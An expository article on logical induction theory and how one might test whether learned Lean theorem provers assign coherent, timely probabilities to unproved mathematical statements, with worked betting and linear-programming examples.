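# Whether Learned Theorem Provers Behave Like the Bounded Reasoners of Logical Induction Theory

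## What logical induction and learned provers each do

Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has neither proved nor refuted. Learned provers are neural networks that write proofs, or guide the search for them, in a formal language that a computer can check. The theory came from research on making AI systems reliable, while the provers came from machine learning, and their builders judge them by how many problems they solve. Mathematicians decide what to work on partly by guessing which statements are true, and a prover has to do something similar because it cannot search every possible proof. Whether training alone gives a prover guesses as good as those the theory describes is an open question.

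Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed the theory in *Logical Induction* (2016) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI. They wanted to help AI researchers get statistical guarantees where these are scarce, such as for systems that reason about what computer programs will do or about their own beliefs. They expected practical systems to keep using heuristics, but hoped engineers could relate those heuristics to an idealised algorithm known to behave well, just as some methods for training neural networks approximate Bayesian inference.

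### Logical uncertainty

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. For example, someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of pi should presumably think there is about a ten per cent chance that it is a 7. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so anyone with a computer can settle the question without observing anything new about the world, whereas no amount of thinking will reveal which way up a coin has landed under a cup.

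Ordinary probability theory does not allow that ten per cent, because one of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, the claim that it is a 7 is a theorem, and a theorem follows from any premise, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument makes the negation certain and gives the claim probability 0. So the probability must be 0 or 1, and the reasoner cannot know which without doing the computation. I. J. Good had noticed the difficulty by 1950. Later authors proposed enforcing the law only once somebody has proved that A implies B, which is sensible but does not settle what the probabilities should be before then.

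The classic defence of probability theory is an argument about betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a person whose probabilities break its laws will accept a set of bets, a "Dutch book", that loses money however things turn out. A reasoner with finite time cannot meet this standard because, as the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990, a bookie can make a Dutch book by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting argument but assume a weaker bookie.

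### Markets, traders and exploitation

We can picture the reasoner as someone who publishes a price each day for every sentence of some formal language and must buy or sell at that price. A share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. Formally, a market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, …, in which every price is a rational number between 0 and 1.

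The market runs alongside a deductive process, a growing list of the sentences proved so far. The list on day n, Dₙ, is finite and contains all earlier lists. In the standard example, Dₙ is all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that have a proof of at most n characters. Bets settle against this process. It never decides some sentences, but bets on them still need a value, so the definition uses worlds, each of which marks every sentence true or false. A world counts on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true, even if it is mathematically impossible. Until the deductive process gets far enough, worlds in which the distant digit is a 7 count, as do worlds in which it isn't and worlds in which it is both a 7 and an 8. Requiring real consistency instead would mean doing the deductive work that the reasoner has not done yet.

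A trader is a betting rule. For each day, it supplies a recipe that takes the price history, including that day's prices, and returns orders to buy or sell specific numbers of shares in logical sentences. A trader is efficiently computable if some program can write out its recipe for day n in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues do not insist on polynomial time. A stricter limit on the traders would give reasoners that need less computation but are less capable.

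Recipes must also be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in price may cause only a tiny change in the order. This rule is needed because a sentence can refer to its own market price. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its price is below 50 cents. A trader who could buy whenever the price was under 50 cents and sell whenever it was 50 or more would trade at every price. Under the continuity rule, a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

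A trader's net worth on day n, in a given world, is the value in that world of everything it has bought and sold through that day, minus what it paid. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and the worlds that count on each day, is bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, relative to a given deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

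Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share a day. Before the proof arrives on day t, the trader can lose at most 50t cents in any world. Afterwards each share is worth a dollar in every remaining world, so the trader makes 50 cents a day without end. Now suppose the trader instead pays 50 cents every day for a share in a sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. The trader's gains grow without limit in some worlds, but the losses grow just as fast in others, so this does not exploit the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never settled. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost 5 dollars, and once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", the twenty shares together are worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining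 world.

The logical induction criterion allows any finite loss, so a market can underprice a theorem for a thousand days and still be a logical inductor, as long as no efficiently computable trading strategy can profit from its prices without limit.

### One trader, with prices

The simplest trader in the 2016 paper bets on price differences between a sentence φ and its double negation, ¬¬φ ("it is not the case that φ is false"). The two are true in exactly the same worlds, so they should have the same price. When their prices differ, the trader buys shares of the cheaper sentence and sells shares of the more expensive one. The number of shares it trades on each side equals the gap between the prices.

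Suppose φ costs 40 cents and ¬¬φ costs 55. The gap is 15 cents, so the trader buys 0.15 shares of φ for 6 cents and sells 0.15 shares of ¬¬φ for 8.25 cents, a gain of 2.25 cents. If φ is true, the trader receives 15 cents for the shares it bought and owes 15 cents on the shares it sold. If φ is false, neither pays anything, so the trader keeps the 2.25 cents either way. In general, trading δ shares on a gap of δ dollars earns δ² dollars, and the trader doesn't need to know what φ means or how likely it is to be true.

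Repeated daily, this trade earns the sum of the squared gaps. That sum is never negative, so the trader exploits the market exactly when the sum grows without bound. This happens if the gap stays at 15 cents. It also happens if the gap shrinks like 1/√n, because the squares are then 1/n, and the sum of 1/n diverges. If the gap shrinks like 1/n, this trader's profit is bounded, but a trader that multiplies its order on day n by n still earns 1/n a day at no risk, which adds up without bound. A logical inductor must therefore close the gap fast enough that no efficient trader, however it scales its bets, can exploit what remains.

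Some other traders profit when the market is slow to raise its prices for theorems that an efficient program can list, and others profit when the prices of related sentences are inconsistent. Logical induction theory has a theorem about each of these failures, and each can serve as a test of a trained prover.

### How the 2016 algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that constructs a market nobody can exploit for any deductive process, which proves that such markets exist.

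The logical induction algorithm begins by listing traders, one for each pair of a computer program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs a trader's program for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program outputs a valid trading strategy, the trader follows it that day; otherwise, the trader makes no trades. The list includes every efficiently computable trader, along with many useless ones.

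The next step caps losses by making a copy of each trader for each whole-dollar budget b. The copy can never be more than b dollars down in any world that counts, because the algorithm scales back its orders when they could exceed the budget and stops it if the money has run out. If the original trader would never have lost b dollars, the copy trades the same way, so any trader that can exploit the market still can, through a copy with a large enough budget.

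The algorithm then merges all the copies into a single firm, giving trader k with budget b the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and leaving trader k out until day k. With these weights, the copies together can never lose more than 2 dollars. If any one trader exploits the market, its winnings eventually exceed the others' losses, so the firm exploits the market too. The algorithm therefore only has to keep the firm from exploiting the market.

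The last step is to set the prices. Suppose the firm trades a single sentence and its rule is to buy 0.6 − p shares at price p, selling if that number is negative. If the price rises when the firm buys and falls when it sells, it settles at 0.6, where the firm does not trade. If the rule is instead to buy 1.5 − p shares, the firm buys at every price, so the price rises to 1 and stops there. The firm still buys half a share, but it pays a dollar per share for something worth at most a dollar. In both cases it cannot gain. When there are many sentences and the orders for each depend on the prices of others, the continuity rule allows Brouwer's fixed point theorem to apply, which guarantees a point where all the prices settle at once. The algorithm searches by brute force for rational prices near that point and stops when the firm's best possible gain on day n is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Over all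 days the firm gains less than a dollar, so it does not exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

This generality comes with what Garrabrant and colleagues call "abysmal runtime". They give no figure because the runtime depends on the order in which the traders and candidate prices are listed. The construction as written tests each candidate price list against every true-or-false assignment to the sentences in play, and fifty sentences have about 10¹⁵ assignments. The proof also gives only a weak bound on convergence. The firm's total gain stays below 1 dollar and the rest of the firm can lose at most 2 dollars, so the proof only limits the gains of a trader with weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ to 3 · 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For the hundredth trader on the list with a one-dollar budget, that is around 8 × 10³⁰ dollars. The trader's actual gains could be far smaller, but the proof does not guarantee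 it.

A better algorithm would not remove the problem entirely. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable rule can give, for every theorem φ and every margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. If such a rule existed, we could decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which is known to be impossible. We would run two searches side by side, one for a proof and the other for a margin ε and a day after the promised date on which the price is still 1 − ε or lower. The first search would end if the sentence is provable. The second would end if it is unprovable, because a logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence settles strictly below 1. A logical inductor can therefore price a theorem at 30 cents on day one million and still satisfy the criterion.

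Apart from its speed, the algorithm is also limited because users cannot direct it to particular questions. A user curious about Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) cannot point it to sentences that bear on the conjecture. It goes through its traders in a fixed order. "Logical Induction" calls the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The paper leaves as an untested empirical question whether a cut-down version, with a limited domain, very simple traders and gradient descent in place of the brute-force search for prices, might learn to respect logical patterns in practice.

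### Lean, tactics and proof states

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), an abridged version of the theory, suggests thinking of the deductive process as a theorem prover and the reasoner as trying to predict what it will prove. A learned prover blurs these roles because it proves new statements and, along the way, scores statements and unfinished proofs that nobody has settled.

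Most current learned provers work in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type and a proof is a value of that type. Lean's kernel checks a proof by checking that the value has the right type. The 2016 paper illustrated the deductive process with mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to an official database. Mathlib, Lean's main library, is now close to such a database, with more than 255,000 formal proofs according to *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026).

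People usually build the proof value with commands called tactics instead of writing it out directly. After each tactic, Lean displays the proof state, which consists of the available assumptions and the remaining goals. In a toy theorem that Kripner and Straka use, a and b are whole numbers, b = 0 is assumed, and the only goal at the start is a − b = a. One tactic rewrites b as 0, which changes the goal to a − 0 = a, and another tactic proves that goal. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

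Tactics can also split a goal into several, all of which need proofs. To show that n · m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0, one can consider separately whether n and m are zero, which gives four goals. Such goals are usually independent, but sometimes they share an undecided quantity. Proving 2 ≤ 5 by way of an intermediate number gives the goals 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5. Each is easy alone, but choosing 7 for ?m proves the first and makes the second false, so any score for one goal depends on what happens to the other.

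A proof can be trusted because the kernel has checked it, but the software around the kernel can let errors through. Kripner and Straka found that their prover had produced 12 invalid proofs on a benchmark's validation set because an older version of the interface they used, which applied tactics one at a time, did not pass each step to the kernel. Lean itself rejected the proofs, and Kripner and Straka now check every finished proof directly in Lean.

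### How learned provers find proofs

Some provers write the whole proof in one go, and the kernel accepts or rejects the result. Others propose one tactic at a time, run it in Lean and use the new proof state to choose the next. The software library *LeanDojo-v2* (2026) supports both. A whole-proof model has to predict the proof state after each line, since Lean gives no feedback until the end. An important advantage of whole-proof generation is that it is ordinary text generation, so any large language model can attempt it with little adaptation.

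On MiniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formalised olympiad and undergraduate problems, Kripner and Straka cite scores of 99.6 per cent for Seed-Prover and 88.1 per cent for Goedel-Prover-V2, both built on large language models, and report 50.8 per cent for their own NanoProof. They trained NanoProof from scratch with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation used for AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's olympiad-level system, so the gap reflects resources at least as much as method. Systems that search through proof states also overlap with those that generate whole proofs. The review of earlier work in *OProver* (2026) lists DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 in both groups, and Seed-Prover relies heavily on feedback from Lean.

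Scores of this kind give little information about individual statements. Goedel-Prover-V2's figure is for 32 attempts per problem, and a problem counts as solved if any attempt works, so a statement the model proves once in 32 tries counts the same as one it proves every time. The success rate, the share of sampled attempts on one statement that yield a valid proof, distinguishes these cases. It is easy to measure for a whole-proof model but less natural for a prover that searches. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) has to list the number of proofs sampled for whole-proof systems and the number of search steps for the others in its comparison, because the two do not convert into each other.

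Step-by-step provers need a way to choose among the proof states they have reached. NanoProof, which closely follows AlphaProof's design, is typical. A single network of about a billion parameters serves as both the actor, which proposes tactics for a proof state, and the critic, which estimates how promising the state is. The search keeps a tree of the states reached so far. It repeatedly picks a promising state, samples a few tactics there, runs them in Lean, discards those that fail, and passes the critic's scores for the new states back up the tree. The tree records that only one of the tactics available at a state has to work, but that every goal a tactic produces needs a proof. Provers of this sort therefore have a mechanism for deciding where to spend effort, which the 2016 algorithm lacks.

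NanoProof's critic predicts how deep the remaining proof will be, on a scale from 1 to 64 where lower is better, rather than estimating a probability. A goal that is certain to be proved after forty steps therefore scores poorly, while a doubtful goal that resembles the last line of many proofs can score very well. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to a market price, because it interprets its training signal in terms of the probability that the proof so far can be completed into a valid one. However, the signal itself comes from Lean's check of each tactic, and the method trains no separate model to estimate that probability. Attempts to spread credit along whole proofs, which would have needed such a model, made training unstable.

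A scorer can also do better at predicting the next proof state without being good at identifying which branches lead to a finished proof. Choudhary (2026), in *Predicting the Next State Is Not Enough*, trained a model to predict an internal representation of the proof state that follows a tactic, and used it to rank the states a fixed tactic-proposer had reached. On a ranking test within single theorems, the model put the right state first 50.18 per cent of the time, against 31.55 per cent for a comparable model trained by a different method. In proof search, ranking with the model solved 282.3 of 987 theorems on average over three runs, fewer than the 308 solved by taking the proposer's tactics in its order of preference.

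Learned provers typically train first on human work and then on their own proofs. Kripner and Straka first trained their network on 10 billion tokens of text related to mathematics and code, then on about 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, each labelled with the tactic used and the depth of proof remaining. The prover then worked through about 97,000 statements that software had translated into Lean. It continued to learn from a store of every proof it found, with a tenth of the training data still coming from humans. Statements it had proved several times running or had always failed to prove came up less often, so training favoured those near the limit of its ability.

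This procedure affects whether the critic's scores can be read as beliefs. The store and the human data contain only successful proofs, so the critic learns only from proof states that were eventually proved. It never trains on a false goal labelled as false, and its scale from 1 to 64 has no value for a goal that cannot be proved. The running tally that decides which statements to attempt next does record failures, but nothing in the training turns that tally into a probability.

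## Turning the logical induction criterion into a test a prover can fail

A real prover leaves a finite record of the numbers it gave to some statements at some points in its training or search. The logical induction criterion is a condition on an infinite sequence of prices, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days does not affect whether a market meets it. They note that a logical inductor would still be one if every price on day 23 were set to 0. Roughly, this is because a trader can gain or lose only a finite amount over finitely many days, whereas exploitation means gaining without limit.

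Suppose a laboratory logs a prover's estimates every day for a year. We can't determine from this log whether the prover satisfies the logical induction criterion. If we take any logical inductor and replace its first 365 price lists with the log, filling in the missing sentences however we like, the result is still a logical inductor, so the log can't prove a violation. It can't prove that the prover satisfies the criterion either, because after a year of perfect prices the prover could price every sentence at 50 cents forever, which a trader could exploit by buying theorems.

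The timely learning requirement is just as loose. For every margin there must be a day N after which the price of the nth sentence on day n stays within that margin of the right probability, but N can be arbitrarily large. To test a prover, we have to set a deadline, such as an estimate above 0.9 by the thousandth theorem in some sequence, and the theory gives no reason to choose that deadline over another.

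To make a test that a prover can fail, a tester has to replace the criterion with a finite condition. The tester must decide which of the prover's numbers to treat as the estimate, which sentence it is an estimate for, what counts as time, and which bets to allow. The same prover can pass or fail depending on these decisions.

### Which number is the estimate

Some provers have a critic whose output already looks like a price. The clearest example is GPT-f, an early prover for the formal language Metamath, described in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020). Its developers labelled each intermediate goal from its proof attempts P if the search resolved it and N if it didn't, and trained the language model to predict the label. The probability that the model gives to P is its estimate of the chance that the search will resolve the goal.

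This probability is closer to the chance that some search has resolved the goal than to the chance that the next one will. The label N covers both false goals and true goals that the search failed to resolve in its limited number of steps. When the same goal had both labels, the developers kept the P, so a goal that one search resolved and nine did not would count as a success in the training data. They also gave a P to every goal from the original human-written proofs.

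When a tactic produces several goals, GPT-f multiplies their estimates to get a value for the whole set. Two goals at 0.8 each get a value of 0.64, which is correct if the goals are independent. But if they are the same goal in different notation, the chance that both are true is 0.8. A critic can thus have sensible estimates for individual goals and an incoherent one for the pair.

The critic in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) "estimates our ability to find a proof for this goal". As in NanoProof, the search passes these estimates back up its tree. A tester could therefore use either the critic's direct output or the value at the root after a search, and the two can differ for the same goal.

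AlphaProof's critic, like NanoProof's, estimates the length of the remaining proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) defines a reward of −1 for each tactic applied, and the critic predicts the total reward from the current proof state. If a tactic splits the goal into independent parts, only the longest branch counts, so two branches that need 3 and 10 more tactics give a total of −10. A tester would have to convert this value into a probability, for example by checking how often AlphaProof proves held-out statements to which the critic assigns −10.

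A conversion like this cannot always make the estimates coherent. Suppose the critic gave −3 to both a statement and its negation, and −20 to both another statement and its negation. Any conversion rule gives equal probabilities to statements with equal values, so for these to be coherent probabilities of truth, all four must be 0.5. The rule would then treat −3 and −20 alike, which discards the information in the critic. Such values are plausible because AlphaProof's network, like NanoProof's, learns from successful attempts, and a false goal has no proof to measure.

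One prover can also have several scores. *HunyuanProver* (2024) describes three critics that can guide the same search. The first uses the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of a tactic. The second learns from labels of +1 and −1, which record whether a proof state can lead to a finished proof, and the third predicts how many steps remain. If the second learned the average label, a score of 0.4 would correspond to a 0.7 probability that the state can lead to a finished proof. The other two scores can't be converted to probabilities this way. A test of the prover's estimates therefore has to specify which score it uses.

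A tester can also use the model's likelihoods instead of the critic. Before it had a trained critic, GPT-f ranked goals by the sum of the log-probabilities of the tactics that led to them. This penalises length heavily, since ten tactics with probability 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.11. The likelihood of a particular valid proof is a lower bound on the chance that the model proves the statement, because the model might also write a different proof. For a whole-proof model, adding up the likelihoods of all valid proofs gives the expected success rate. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens, as *HunyuanProver* does, removes the penalty for length, but the result is no longer the probability of any event.

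The success rate is easier to interpret, and some training methods compute it anyway. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* averages the results of several proofs sampled for the same statement to measure how easy the statement is, so that a bad step is penalized more heavily on an easy problem. As an estimate of truth, though, the success rate is useless for anything the model cannot yet prove, because it is 0 for both a theorem out of the model's reach and that theorem's negation. A small success rate also takes many samples to measure. A model that fails all 32 attempts might still have a success rate of almost 9 per cent, since a model with that rate would fail all 32 about one time in twenty.

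Finally, the tester can ask a language model for a probability, either by having it write one down or by reading off how much probability it puts on answering "yes". The wording of the question then becomes part of the test. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, treats each phrasing of a question as a separate market for the same share and requires all of them to have the same price. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, caution that a model's responses may not correspond to its "true" beliefs in any meaningful sense. This worry seems worse for provers trained mostly on writing Lean, since their answers to questions in English may have little to do with how they search.

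### Which sentence the estimate is about

In logical induction, a share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true, but hardly any of the numbers above are estimates of truth. GPT-f's critic and the one in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* estimate whether a particular system will find a proof. Different laws apply depending on whether we take a share to pay out on truth or on that system finding a proof. The table assumes that Lean's logic is consistent.

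| A share in A pays 1 if | Estimates for A and not-A | If Lean has checked that A implies B |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | must add up to exactly 1 | B needs at least as high an estimate as A |
| A has a proof | must add up to at most 1 | B needs at least as high an estimate as A |
| this prover proves A within its budget | must add up to at most 1 | no constraint |

The sum can be below 1 in the second row because some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof, and in the third row because the prover may run out of time before finding either. The third row has no constraint on implications because a prover may prove A but fail to prove B, even when A implies B.

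If an open conjecture is far too hard for the prover, a critic that gives 0.01 to the conjecture and 0.01 to its negation may be exactly right about the prover's chances of proving either. A tester who reads these numbers as probabilities of truth would buy half a share of each for a total of 1 cent, collect 50 cents whichever is true, and report a serious failure. The reverse mistake, reading probabilities of truth as the prover's chances of success, makes the test much easier to pass, because a critic that gives 0 to everything then satisfies every constraint in the third row.

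One possible repair is to divide the estimate for A by the sum of the estimates for A and not-A, and treat the result as the probability that A is true. Estimates of 0.02 and 0.01 become 0.67 and 0.33. This might be a reasonable guess, since a higher estimate for A than for not-A is some evidence for A. But the new numbers add up to 1 by construction, so the tester can no longer test negation and has to test conjunctions or implications instead.

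The theory can accommodate the narrower readings too. If we fix the prover's weights, budget and random seed, then "this prover proves A within its budget" is a mathematical sentence about what a computer program will do, and a logical inductor assigns prices to such sentences.

### What plays the part of time

Each day in the theory gives the reasoner more computation, adds sentences to the deductive process, and gives the traders more running time. No single quantity in a prover corresponds to all three.

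Training is the closest match. AlphaProof's main training phase used about 80,000 TPU-days of computation (a TPU is a Google AI chip), as the system tried to prove or disprove statements from a collection of around 80 million. Hubert and colleagues show that the proportion it had decided rose steadily. The decided statements can serve as the deductive process, and copies of the network saved at different stages of training can supply the prices. The tester would need to keep some statements out of training, because otherwise a rising estimate might only reflect memory.

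Search effort could also serve as the clock. The weights stay fixed, and the estimate for a statement changes as the search tree grows. Each statement has its own clock in this case, so comparing A with not-A is fair only if both have had the same amount of search. Hubert and colleagues found that raising AlphaProof's search from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours per problem increased the share solved by more than ten percentage points on two of their benchmarks. AlphaProof can also keep training on variants of a single hard problem, which solved a further 15 per cent of the problems on the same two benchmarks. This training is a third kind of clock, which runs only for the target problem.

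Successive versions of a model also form a sequence, but usually a short one. GPT-f's developers retrained the whole model on both of its objectives at each round, using all the proofs from earlier rounds. A tester could compare the rounds, but so few data points give little evidence of a trend.

A useful test has to involve a prover that is still learning or still searching, because a model with frozen weights and a fixed amount of search per statement cannot be a logical inductor, however well it was trained. A logical inductor's prices converge to 1 for provable sentences and to values below 1 for all others. If the prices never changed, checking for a price of exactly 1 would decide whether any sentence has a proof, which no program can do for a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic. Testing a finished prover on successive days would therefore reveal nothing about that particular model,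 since every such prover fails.

### Which traders to allow

The theory limits traders to polynomial time, but this limit rules out no trader in a finite test. It restricts only how fast a trader's running time grows, and a program can store any finite list of bets as a fixed table. A trader could store which statements in a benchmark are true and make money from any prover that had honest doubts about them. This is the old problem of a bookie who knows a fact that the reasoner doesn't.

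So the tester has to limit what the traders know. One approach is to fix some simple betting rules in advance and settle the bets on results that come in later. Another is to allow only bets that pay off however the open questions turn out, so that the traders need to know only how the statements are related.

A fair test should record which logical relations it takes as given, because proving a new relation can make a prover's estimates exploitable even if they don't change. Suppose a prover's estimate is 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B, and A implies B, but nobody has proved the implication. In the theory, a world where A is true and B is false still counts as possible, so no trader has a sure profit. Once Lean checks a proof of the implication, a trader can sell half a share of A for 35 cents and buy half a share of B for 20 cents. The payouts cancel if A and B are both true or both false, and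 the trader gets another 50 cents if only B is true, so the profit is at least 15 cents. Negation and conjunction are safe to take as given, since a reasoner needs no lemma to recognise them. An implication with a long proof is more contentious, and a test that includes many of these will mostly measure whether the prover knows the library.

### Guaranteed profit as a linear program

Once the tester has chosen the sentences and the relations between them, a short calculation finds the best risk-free bet. Number the sentences and list the worlds, which are the combinations of true and false that the relations permit. Let pᵢ be the estimate for sentence i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if sentence i is true in world j and 0 otherwise. A bettor who buys bᵢ shares of sentence i pays bᵢpᵢ and receives bᵢ if the sentence is true. A negative bᵢ means selling. The guaranteed profit is what the bettor makes in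 the worst world, with the best choice of bets:

maximum over b, with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of the minimum over worlds j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

The limit on Σᵢ|bᵢ| caps the total number of shares bought and sold at one. Without this limit, a bettor with any sure profit could double it by doubling the bets. Andrews and Sarkar use this formula to measure incoherence, building on de Finetti's theorem that a sure profit exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

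We can remove the minimum by introducing a number t for the profit, requiring the bettor to make at least t in every world, and maximising t. If we also split each bet into an amount bought and an amount sold, every condition is linear. The problem is then a linear program, which standard software solves quickly when there are not too many worlds.

If the estimates are 0.7 for A and 0.5 for not-A, the bettor sells half a share of each, for 35 cents and 25 cents. Exactly one of the two is true, so the bettor pays out 50 cents and is guaranteed a profit of 10. If the estimates are about proofs instead of truth, both shares might pay nothing, leaving the bettor with all 60 cents, but the guaranteed profit is still 10. If the estimates are 0.3 and 0.5, the bettor buys half a share of each. This guarantees a profit of 10 cents if one of the statements must be true, but not if both might lack a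 proof.

The guaranteed profit also equals the distance from the estimates to the nearest coherent assignment, where distance means the largest change to any single estimate. For 0.7 and 0.5, the nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4, so the distance is 0.10. No bettor can guarantee more than this. At prices of 0.6 and 0.4, every bet breaks even on average over the possible worlds, weighted by the probabilities those prices describe. The actual prices differ from these by at most 10 cents a share, so a bettor with one share to trade makes at most 10 cents on average, and the worst case cannot be better than the average. Showing that some bettor always reaches this limit is harder. Dragonevskiy gives a short proof using a minimax theorem and says that the result was already known.

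Because the measure is a distance per estimate, it shrinks when a contradiction is spread over more statements. In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to a stock's return falling in each of two neighbouring ranges, and 0.8167 to its falling in either. The gap is about 0.033, but the bettor has to trade three sentences to collect it, so the profit per share is about 0.011. The same gap between a statement and its negation would earn about 0.017 per share. Testers should be careful when comparing figures from negations with figures from longer chains of reasoning.

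Noise is a more practical problem. Suppose we estimate a model's probabilities by asking it the same question 32 times and taking the proportion of "yes" answers, and its underlying rates for A and not-A are a coherent 0.5 each. Chance alone will usually make the two measured proportions add up to something other than 1, and the typical guaranteed profit will be about 0.05. Because the linear program maximizes profit, the result is never negative, so errors can't cancel out. A tester has to compare the result with what a coherent but noisy model would produce.

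A guaranteed profit of zero does not make a prover a good judge of mathematics. A critic that gives 1 to a false statement and 0 to its negation is still coherent. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point about a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent. They also point out that the guaranteed profit depends on which questions the tester asks, and that adding questions can never lower it.

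### Traders limited to a few sentences

The number of worlds can double with each new sentence, so the full calculation soon becomes infeasible. Dragonevskiy instead restricts the traders. A trader of level k may hold shares in at most k sentences at once, and these must be related by a simple rule of inference. Level 2 covers a sentence and its negation, or two phrasings of the same sentence. Level 3 covers a conjunction and its two parts, or the three sentences A, "A implies B" and B.

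A critic that gives every statement probability 0.5 shows what the levels can miss. It would get a perfect score from a tester who checked only negations. Suppose the tester instead asks about "A and B", "A and not B", "B and not A" and "neither A nor B", exactly one of which is true. A trader who may trade only two of these has no sure profit, because two mutually exclusive statements can each have probability 0.5. A trader who may trade three can sell a third of a share of each, receiving 0.50 and paying out at most 0.33, for a guaranteed profit of about 0.17. If all four are allowed, selling a quarter of a share of each brings in 0.50 and pays out 0.25, for a guaranteed profit of 0.25.

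The guaranteed profit never decreases from one level to the next, and it reaches its full value when k equals the number of sentences, so a result at level k is a lower bound on the prover's incoherence. For a fixed k, the computation required grows only polynomially with the number of sentences, because each small group needs only a small linear program. A thousand statements contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, with at most eight worlds per triple. In practice, the tester needs to check only the groups that some rule connects. Checking whether the whole set is coherent is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Dragonevskiy concludes that any bounded reasoner, human or machine, can be coherent only up to some level.

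These limits on traders differ from those in the theory, where a trader can hold as many sentences as it has time to write down and can keep trading forever. The linear program considers a single day, and a prover against which no trader has a guaranteed profit today might become incoherent with more training.

The test follows the theory more closely if the tester tracks profit over time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an efficient program lists groups of sentences, with exactly one true sentence in each group, then the sum of a logical inductor's prices for the nth group on day n approaches 1. The guaranteed profit on that group therefore approaches 0, even if nobody finds out until much later which sentence is true. A tester can imitate this by generating such groups in order of difficulty and measuring the profit on the nth group with the nth saved copy of the prover. If the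 profit stays level while the prover solves more problems, that is evidence that the prover isn't learning the relation between the sentences. The strength of the evidence depends on how quickly we think a good reasoner should learn it, which the theory doesn't specify.

Both papers that supply the finite measure apply it to general language models. Dragonevskiy's experiments use models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and Andrews and Sarkar use fifteen models' forecasts of stock returns. Neither paper tests a prover or directly checks the theorems of logical induction.

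## Testing whether a prover learns easily generated truths before it can prove them

Suppose a slow computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all its inputs. For any given input n, the statement "the output on n is 0, 1 or 2" can still be proved by running the program. The statement takes a moment to write down, but the run might take centuries. Someone who had seen the results of several hundred shorter runs would be confident about the next one without waiting for it.

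Garrabrant and colleagues use this example to explain provability induction, their central theorem about timely learning. If an efficient program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then the probability that a logical inductor assigns to φₙ on day n tends to 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. If the program lists sentences that the axioms refute, the probability tends to 0. So if the deductive process proves φₙ only on day f(n), then for large n the probability is already close to 1 f(n) − n days earlier, and this lead can grow without limit.

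The choice to check the nth theorem on day n is arbitrary. A program that lists the whole family can also list only the theorems whose numbers are squares, so the probability a logical inductor assigns to theorem number n² on day n must also tend to 1. The same holds for any other polynomial in n. For large n, the probability of φₙ stays near 1 on every day after day n.

The theorem covers only the instances. The general claim about the slow program has no proof, so the probability a logical inductor assigns it converges to a value strictly below 1. The inductor can be almost certain of each instance while remaining unsure that the program behaves this way on every input.

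### The trader behind the theorem

Suppose the price of the listed theorems drops to 90 cents or less infinitely often. A trader can wait for such a day, buy one share, and hold it until the deductive process proves the theorem. The share is then worth a dollar in every world consistent with what has been proved, so the trader has gained at least 10 cents. It then repeats this with the next listed theorem priced at 90 cents or less. It never risks more than 90 cents at a time, and its gains grow without limit, so it exploits the market. Since no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, the price can drop that low only finitely often. The same argument works for any other price below a dollar.

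The trader might wait a day for the first proof, a year for the next and a million years for the one after that. These delays don't affect the theorem's proof because exploitation has no time limit, but for the same reason the theorem gives no date by which the prices must be right.

In the formal proof, traders must be continuous, so the trader cannot jump from buying nothing to buying a share when the price crosses 90 cents. Instead, it buys a full share at 90 cents or less, nothing at 95 cents or more, and a linearly decreasing fraction in between. This reduces its smallest gain per share to 5 cents.

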